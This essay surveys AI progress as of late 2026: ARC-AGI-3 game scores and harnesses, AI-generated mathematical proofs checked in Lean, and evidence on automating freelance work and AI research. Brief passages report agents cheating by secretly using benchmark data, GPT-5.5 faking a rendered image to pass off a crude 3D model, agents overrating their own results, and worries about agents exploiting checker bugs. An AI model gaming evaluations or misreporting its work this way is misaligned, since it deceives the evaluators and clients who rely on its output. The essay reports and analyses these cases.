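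Sol scored much higher on the public games with more elaborate harnesses, reaching 85.1% with NVIDIA's and 95.4% with the one built by Zeng and colleagues. When a game scored below 80, Zeng's team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the average. Both teams also told the model how to approach the task, by making predictions or writing the rules as a program, so people supplied part of the method, as they did with MAKER and the Tower of Hanoi. The Provider Adapter supplies only memory, so Astra's result is better evidence of what the model itself can do.

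Even the elaborate harnesses need not contain knowledge of particular games. NVIDIA's earlier system had six specialised agents and 4,690 lines of code for checking rules against past events. NVIDIA replaced it with one agent and 50 lines of instructions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the controlling program has no game-solving logic and the agent starts each game without files from the previous one. Sol evidently had much of the ability needed for these games in July, but its results with the standard harness did not show it.

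### Practice on similar puzzles

Some of the gains on the grid puzzles came from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which exist for that purpose. The winners of the 2025 contest used hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The company Poetiq used its own software to get 75% from GPT-5.2, above the average tester's 60%, but one critic objected that the approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not work elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

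Hidden test sets stop a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar tasks. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a reasoning test, its score rose just as much on the other half. Developers can train models on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games or build more like them, and no company has published enough about its training to show whether it did. More is known about the training of Frieder's system. For each contest, one of the submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and the system records its agents' attempts for use in such training.

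Practice is unlikely to explain all of Astra's score, because each hidden game has its own rules and Astra still had to find them. GPT-5.5 scored just 0.43% on the games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but reached 50% on the public ones in NVIDIA's harness. Even that model could therefore learn unfamiliar games when it had a good way to store what it found. In Chollet's terms, though, the same score indicates less intelligence if a model has trained on thousands of exploration games, because it brings more experience to the test and has less far to generalise.

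### Actions, money and data

In a Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to continue needing fewer actions even after models could finish the games, because models would have to explore more. Instead it found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

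Comparing costs is harder. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game completed. The cheapest of the top systems on its community leaderboard scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 per game, which is close to the $17.78 a tester earned for a completed game. People are far more efficient if only energy is counted, since ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game.

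With the adapter, Astra's runs cost less as its reasoning effort increased. This is probably because longer reasoning reduces wasted moves, and each move requires another request that includes a long history.

These figures exclude what a model learned before the test. Action efficiency measures experience within a game, which is only one part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. Language models have already trained on trillions of tokens, far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, though people also start with years of seeing and handling objects. Astra has therefore matched people at learning from a few hundred moves, but not at learning from little data overall.

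Systems that start with much less prior knowledge do much worse. One example is Vakde's network, which had only the puzzles to learn from. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the example grids, and it solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It needs no training data, but Case and Danger supplied its prior knowledge by building in the basic patterns it looks for.

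### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, and says that Astra can build a working model of an unfamiliar environment and reach goals in it without instructions. ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was one. The benchmark's games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed, reachable goal. Problems outside the games often have none of these properties.

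The foundation is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

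## New mathematical results

Unlike an ARC-AGI game, whose designers know how to win it, an open mathematical problem has no known solution. A model that solves one therefore cannot have copied the solution from its training data, unless the data contain a forgotten solution to an obscure problem. That is hardly possible for a conjecture that generations of mathematicians have worked on. The training data do contain the techniques those mathematicians developed, so the result can be new even if the methods are not. A computer can also check the proof, which guards against convincing arguments that contain an error.

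### What a Lean certificate confirms

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of checked mathematics that new proofs can build on (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

A successful check confirms the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem its author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless Lean version covers all natural numbers:

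$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard therefore recommends checking four things about code written by AI: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

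A certificate may also fail to support the written proof that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. In such a case the theorem is still correct, but the certificate does not verify the written proof.

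### 372 problems out of about 4,000

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, a figure also reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
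|---|---|---|
| Some result published | 372 | 9% |
| Solved in full | about 234 (63% of the 372) | 6% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 (27%) | 3% |
| Complete Lean certificate | about 156 (42%) | 4% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 (21%) | 2% |

The model therefore made progress on about one in eleven problems. Although that success rate would be low for a product, it is remarkable for problems that specialists had not solved.

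Counterexamples make up only about a fifth of the results. One concerns Borsuk's conjecture that any shape in n dimensions can be cut into n + 1 pieces, each with a smaller diameter than the whole. The model found a shape in nine dimensions that can't be cut this way. A single example can refute a general claim, and a program can sometimes find one by searching many candidates. Most of the other results are general proofs, which have to cover every case.

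*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes many results about computation. One is a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps. The school method takes about n³, so for n = 10,000 the new method cuts the number of steps from roughly 10¹² to 10⁹, ignoring constant factors. Another result shows that making random choices does not let a program with very little memory solve more problems.

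The release also includes two results on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle in every direction. One settles a form of the conjecture in four dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that in 2026 Hong Wang won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, largely for proving the standard three-dimensional version with Joshua Zahl.

Some of the papers had mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours of release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and says none of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

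Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in algebra since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. In mid-November, many of the results had yet to undergo all four of Buzzard's tests, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

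### A fluid flow that blows up

One recent result has a main idea that can be followed without much mathematics. It concerns the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction:

$$\partial_t u + (u \cdot \nabla)u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is an outside force. The second equation means the fluid keeps its volume. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its motion becomes infinitely violent in a finite time.

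The hard part is to make the flow blow up while the force stays smooth. If any force were allowed, you could simply invent a flow that blows up and use the first equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally blow up too.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University achieved this in September 2026 with significant help from AI. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, outlined their strategy in a post on Mastodon. The strategy starts with a broad, smooth flow and adds a small, tightly packed ripple in one place. The broad flow makes the ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the broad flow. Once the ripple dominates, a finer one grows in the same way, and the process repeats.

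Some invented numbers show how infinitely many stages can fit into a finite time. Suppose that at stage n the existing flow amplifies a ripple at a rate of 4^n, and that the ripple starts at e^(−2^n) of its final size. It then needs 2^n/4^n = 1/2^n units of time to grow, and the stages together take

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = 2$$

At stage 5, the ripple starts at about a hundred-trillionth of its final size and needs only 1/32 of a unit of time. By time 2, the flow has gone through every stage and blown up. In this simplified picture, the outside force can stay smooth because it only has to introduce extremely small ripples and correct small errors.

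*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Earlier work on similar equations had produced a force with only limited smoothness, whereas Alpöge and Buckmaster produced a completely smooth one. Tao does not separate the AI's contribution from theirs. The result is therefore evidence that a model can help experts complete a strategy that people devised, but not that it could have devised the strategy itself.

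On 20 November, the two of them and Matei Coiculescu published a readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes this as the best understood of three results from that day, all produced with heavy use of AI. The second is a similar proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction. It follows one of the routes experts expected, which is to compute an approximate solution that nearly repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact solution lies close by. The third, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, existed only as Lean code.

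### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood cases, every point where the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2.

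These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly x^θ. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. With θ = 7/8, the estimate could be wrong by about 10²¹, or 5% of the total, but with θ = 1/2 it could be wrong by about 10¹².

In August 2026, Anthropic published a result on a related question, which Claude had found after being asked to work on the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. OpenAI's October release contained a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing slice at the edge of the strip. Six weeks later, Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis that he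 had found with Claude.

Alpöge worked with Claude for months, according to a Quanta article that Torres summarises. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he began with a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another where two ideas might be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, but Alpöge's guidance makes it weaker evidence than the October results of what a model can do by itself.

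The proof is 17 million lines long. The day after the proof was released, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that it passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement. Several programs by different developers then checked the proof.

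Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an agent do so unless asked to. Two of the checkers, including one that Breitner wrote, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

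Nobody yet understands the argument as a whole. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had described the general problem a week earlier in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

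Readable proofs by people have the opposite weakness. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that mathematicians do not write their papers in the strict formal steps that define a proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that set out a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had found problems in it.

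### Old techniques and new ideas

Mathematicians disagree about how original these results are, partly because they judge different things. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who looked at the achievement, says in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that one proof in the October release would earn a person "an instant Fields Medal". Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas goes further and thinks people have permanently lost their place as the main provers of theorems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) notes that Buckmaster compared the moment to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

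In April 2026, before the results described here, David Bessis argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard part of mathematics is often finding the right definitions. On this view, a model could prove many theorems and still leave the most creative work undone.

The 7/8 result shows why the question is difficult. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for isolating numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who rated its originality as "nothing much", but also the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Even if the two methods were already available, specialists had not found a way to combine them.

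That kind of combination is itself a skill, and the smaller model that Sun and colleagues trained in 2025 could hardly combine two skills it had learned separately. OpenAI's model also went beyond the obvious combination in at least one case, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. A natural way to extend that result was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release.

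Many human proofs would fail a test that required entirely new techniques. Bessis describes the second-best theorem of his career as shockingly easy to prove. The preliminaries reworked about a dozen classical papers with slightly more general assumptions, and the rest took a few pages. He thinks the original part was the definitions, one of which later helped him settle a classical conjecture. The human strategy behind the Euler result also resembles an older method called convex integration, though it differs in how little the small ripples affect the larger flow.

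A fairer question would be whether a model introduces ideas that mathematicians go on to use for other problems, but it is too early to tell. Four other papers in the October release cite the 7/8 result, and so does later work, but a paper can use a theorem without using the ideas in its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people first have to extract the ideas from the code. Tao's first impression is that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of deep connections between number theory and other fields. This suggests the proof relies heavily on existing mathematics, but does not rule out new ideas.

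A proof can also settle a problem without giving mathematicians what they wanted from it. A few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil that problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well without knowing the answer, so much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop while solving it.

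### How the problems were chosen and solved

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so 9% is not a success rate for open problems in general. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI earlier announced a rate of 45%. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on which problems a company selects and how much computing power it uses. The problems also vary in importance. The October release covers 90 of the "top 500" open problems on one list, but AI models produced that ranking. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that mathematicians have sorted by significance, which allows a better comparison between models.

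The published material includes little about the model's search. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts only for those ten. For the other results, outsiders cannot see how much guidance the model received or which approaches it abandoned. The summaries leave out most of the search, and even a chain of thought can omit things that influenced an answer.

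Most of the October results do not seem to have come from an enormous number of attempts. Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI told reporters most came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failure used as much computation as a success, OpenAI spent about 4,000 × 3/372 ≈ 32 hours for each problem with a result. The 7/8 proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computation.

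A checker makes repeated attempts far more useful because it can pick out a correct proof from any number of wrong ones. As with pass@k, one correct proof is enough. A solved problem therefore shows that the system can find a proof, but not how often its unchecked arguments are right.

An earlier test shows how hard it is to measure success without a checker. In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, ten research problems whose authors had not published their solutions. The rules did not allow human help. According to The Stack, OpenAI believed its model might have solved five, but its researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept no clear record of the exchanges. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

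## What the evidence implies about a path to superintelligence

A model that proves theorems specialists could not prove is already better than nearly everyone at one kind of intellectual work. Superintelligence means ability well beyond that of the best people in nearly all intellectual work, from science and engineering to business and politics. The argument that present methods lead there, meaning larger models, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses, depends on five premises:

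1. Reasoning keeps improving with more training and computing power.
2. The improvement carries over from work that a program can check to work that it cannot.
3. Models can pursue a goal for months.
4. Models can learn from experience in a way that lasts.
5. Models can improve AI research itself.

Strong evidence that models can improve AI research would make some of the other premises less important. If AI systems become very good at this research, they may find a way to supply whatever today's models lack. This would mean going beyond present methods, so a sceptic could be right that language models are missing something essential but wrong to expect superintelligence to take a long time.

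### Whether reasoning keeps improving

This premise has the best support. On Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks, models went from solving nothing to outscoring the best classical planners. Leech and colleagues recall that five years before OpenAI published its 722 papers, every AI system struggled with simple school word problems. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

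Past progress does not show where future progress will stop. A test that models have nearly mastered cannot measure further improvement, and ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model little about problems it never solves. Researchers have found plateaus in particular models and subjects, but they have not found a general plateau.

### Work that no program can check

A program can check a proof, but a person has to judge whether a client will like an advertisement. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on work that needs this kind of human judgement. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers, each with its brief and the freelancer's starting files. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's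 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* report later scores.

| Published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
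| October 2025 | Best agent | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better harnesses probably account for part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would. But Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 (17.9%) in Anthropic's table, so the models themselves have very likely improved a lot.

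The rise shows that models are also improving at work that has no automatic check, but practice on checkable problems may not be the cause. Developers can also train models on human judgments of design or writing, and they disclose little about how much of this they do.

Training on such work would be easier if an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its average pass rate for earlier models matched theirs. But it passed two newer models' projects more than twice as often as people did (17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8). In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of it, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D file. Using this judge's verdicts to reward a model would risk teaching it to make more convincing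 fakes.

Research ideas are harder still to judge, since nobody knows how a proposal will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt confident. Another researcher's scores would favour the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%. The newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

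With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is about 5 percentage points. Even Fable 5 was only about two standard deviations above chance, so the test is too small to rank the models. It also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the preferred research would have worked, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it.

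*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) offers another sign that greater technical skill does not always come with better judgment. Of 11 models, GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on a well-known coding test but second on the paper's test of taste, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on coding and tenth on taste. Developers may be able to train for taste directly. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees early signs of taste in Faraday, a relatively small model that the start-up Inherent trained to supervise larger ones in scientific work.

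### Goals that take months

According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two language models and reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. These runs are long, but several months is more than ten times as long.

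How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to whether a model can finish it. On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates did not fall as human working time rose. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The frequency of feedback probably matters more. The agents in the week-long runs received a score after each attempt, so they could drop a bad idea quickly. Someone who runs a clinical trial or builds up a company may learn only after months that an early decision was wrong. A model doing such work would have to look for errors in its own work without waiting for a score. The Center for AI Safety found that its working agents overrated their own results, which is why it added the critic.

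### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means improving through experience while in use and keeping the improvement. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns in use has to be stored in its context or its files. Chen and colleagues used files. Their agents began each attempt in a fresh session with a record of their earlier attempts and scores, and could read one another's results on a shared forum.

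Notes work well for storing facts, such as which training method failed last night, but it is less clear that they make a model more skilled. In *Continual-ARC*, memory saved agents effort on tasks they had already seen, but not on new ones.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers this a basic flaw. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people write, have no real goal in the world, and cannot learn from what happens to them after training. RLVR weakens his argument about imitation because it rewards results, but his point about learning after training still holds for the systems described here.

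Developers have a slower substitute, which is to train the next model on records of what the last one did, as Frieder's system for the ARC-AGI contests allows. If a company releases a better model every few months, the company and its models together retain what they learn, even though no single model does. That might be enough for superintelligence. It would work less well where the lessons are private, as in a single hospital or laboratory, or too rare to train on.

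### AI systems that do AI research

Chen and colleagues built their automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent reads earlier work, proposes a way to train a small model out of a fault such as deception or flattery, runs the training for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and sees the score. Five agents work on each fault for up to two days. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

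$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a poor result on any one benchmark lowers the overall score sharply. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40.

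The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top methods also improved scores on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

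Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by secretly using benchmark data, and the researchers excluded those runs. The study shows that agents can search for a solution cheaply and well once people have defined the fault and built a good test for it.

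Jaffe and Sherburn made a fairer comparison in *TasteVal* (2026). They wanted to measure how well a model designs experiments, apart from how well it writes code. The model describes an experiment, a separate agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The human experts worked the same way on the same eight problems in AI research, with the same 40 hours on one processor, and could revise their ideas as they went. The measure compares how much computation each side needed:

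$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

The multiplier is how many times faster a model matches an expert's best result. If the expert took all 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per run against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. These models are pulling ahead of experts more slowly in the quality of their final results, which has doubled relative to the experts' only about every 15 months, and that pace has not increased.

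The models also depend on a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts never attempted the hidden version, so the true gap with people may be smaller. The models also handled random variation poorly. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

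A multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal would make AI research less than 2.3 times as fast, because TasteVal covers only part of the work. Suppose half the time in a project goes into the kind of experiments TasteVal measures, and the other half into choosing the problem and waiting for large training runs. The whole project would then be about 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2.3) = 1.4 times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time, it would be only twice as fast. TasteVal leaves out choosing the problem, which is close to what TASTE measures, and the models did badly on TASTE.

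Small gains can still compound if each model helps to build the next. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small, cleanly scored problems carries over to the large, messy ones in leading laboratories. There is strong evidence that models speed up AI research on well-defined problems, but the case for self-sustaining acceleration depends mostly on that assumption.

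### Earlier predictions

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he predicted that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. More broadly, he thinks a machine needs to learn how the world behaves by observing it. Current models aren't a clean test of that view, because many also learn from images. They are improving at physical tasks, at least in simulation. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

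François Chollet's group, ARC Prize, tied its doubts to a measurement. It expected people to keep learning new games in fewer moves than AI, but Astra's results disproved this within months. The group says its tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it now looks for that gap in open-ended problems. Evidence can change the conclusions of this approach, which is a strength. The danger is that the gap comes to mean whatever models cannot do yet, in which case its existence is little evidence of how long it will last.

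Some enthusiasts' forecasts have been no better. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. By then, the best agents could complete only a few in every hundred freelance projects. OpenAI has a better record with a more modest forecast. In October 2025, it set a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the intern he had wanted, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. However, there is no agreed standard for an AI "intern", and both men work for the company that sells the model. Brockman's statement is also hard to reconcile with the model's failure on four out of five freelance projects, unless AGI means something narrower than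 ARC Prize's definition.

The best argument that present methods will suffice rests on the rate of change, and doesn't require AGI to have arrived already. Models have learned one supposedly human skill after another, often within a year or two of a confident prediction that they would not, and they are starting to help with the research that produces the next model. The best argument against is that nearly all the fastest progress has come where someone could define success in advance. The two sides should therefore expect different results from tests like TASTE. If new models still score close to chance on larger and better versions of such tests in a year or two, the sceptics' case will be much stronger.

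### From one result to a general conclusion

When Apple's researchers reported that reasoning models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in a June 2025 essay whether this was a knockout blow for language models. He saw the result as support for his long-standing argument that neural networks generalise poorly outside their training distribution. Five months later, a small model using the MAKER harness completed more than a million moves of the same puzzle. Marcus can fairly reply that he has always recommended combining neural networks with ordinary programs. But Apple's result showed a limit on models working in one particular way, not on what systems built from them could do.

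A model's failure is better evidence of a lasting limit if it persists in larger models, with better harnesses and after relevant training, or if someone can prove that the model's design rules out success. The theorems about a single forward pass come closest to such a proof, but models can get around those limits by writing out their steps. Most of the failures on puzzles and altered problems shrank greatly in newer models. It is too early to tell whether models' unreliable judgment about research will persist.

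Success in mathematics does not establish general superiority. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but only 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Mathematics suits current methods unusually well because, unlike in an architect's design for a bathroom, the problem is fully stated, an attempt requires only computing power, and Lean can check the result.

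The Remote Labor Index covers only part of intellectual work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with a client or waiting for results, and they judge agents against the work of one competent freelancer. A score of 100% would show that agents can do much freelance work, but a superintelligence would have to do far better than the freelancers, and also negotiate, manage and persuade.

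### Whether the reasoning has to be human-like

Superintelligence is defined by level of ability, so a system doesn't have to reason as people do to qualify. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 by a method that no school teaches, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November passed every check, although nobody yet understands it as a whole.

Most research, including most of the research that improves AI, does not need ideas of a kind that nobody has had before, though some advances may well need them. Models could therefore contribute to most research even if, as some people object, they only recombine existing ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final solutions against the published literature and found no entirely new components. The experts' solutions contained none either: 72% combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe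 and 8% changed a known method in some way. The mathematical results also show that recombination can achieve a lot.

The human ability to learn from very few examples could matter for superintelligence. In mathematics or programming, a model can make up for slow learning with millions of attempts, but it cannot rerun a war, an election or a decades-long medical study. Where events cannot be repeated, progress may depend on how well a system generalises from scarce evidence, and adding computing power may help less.

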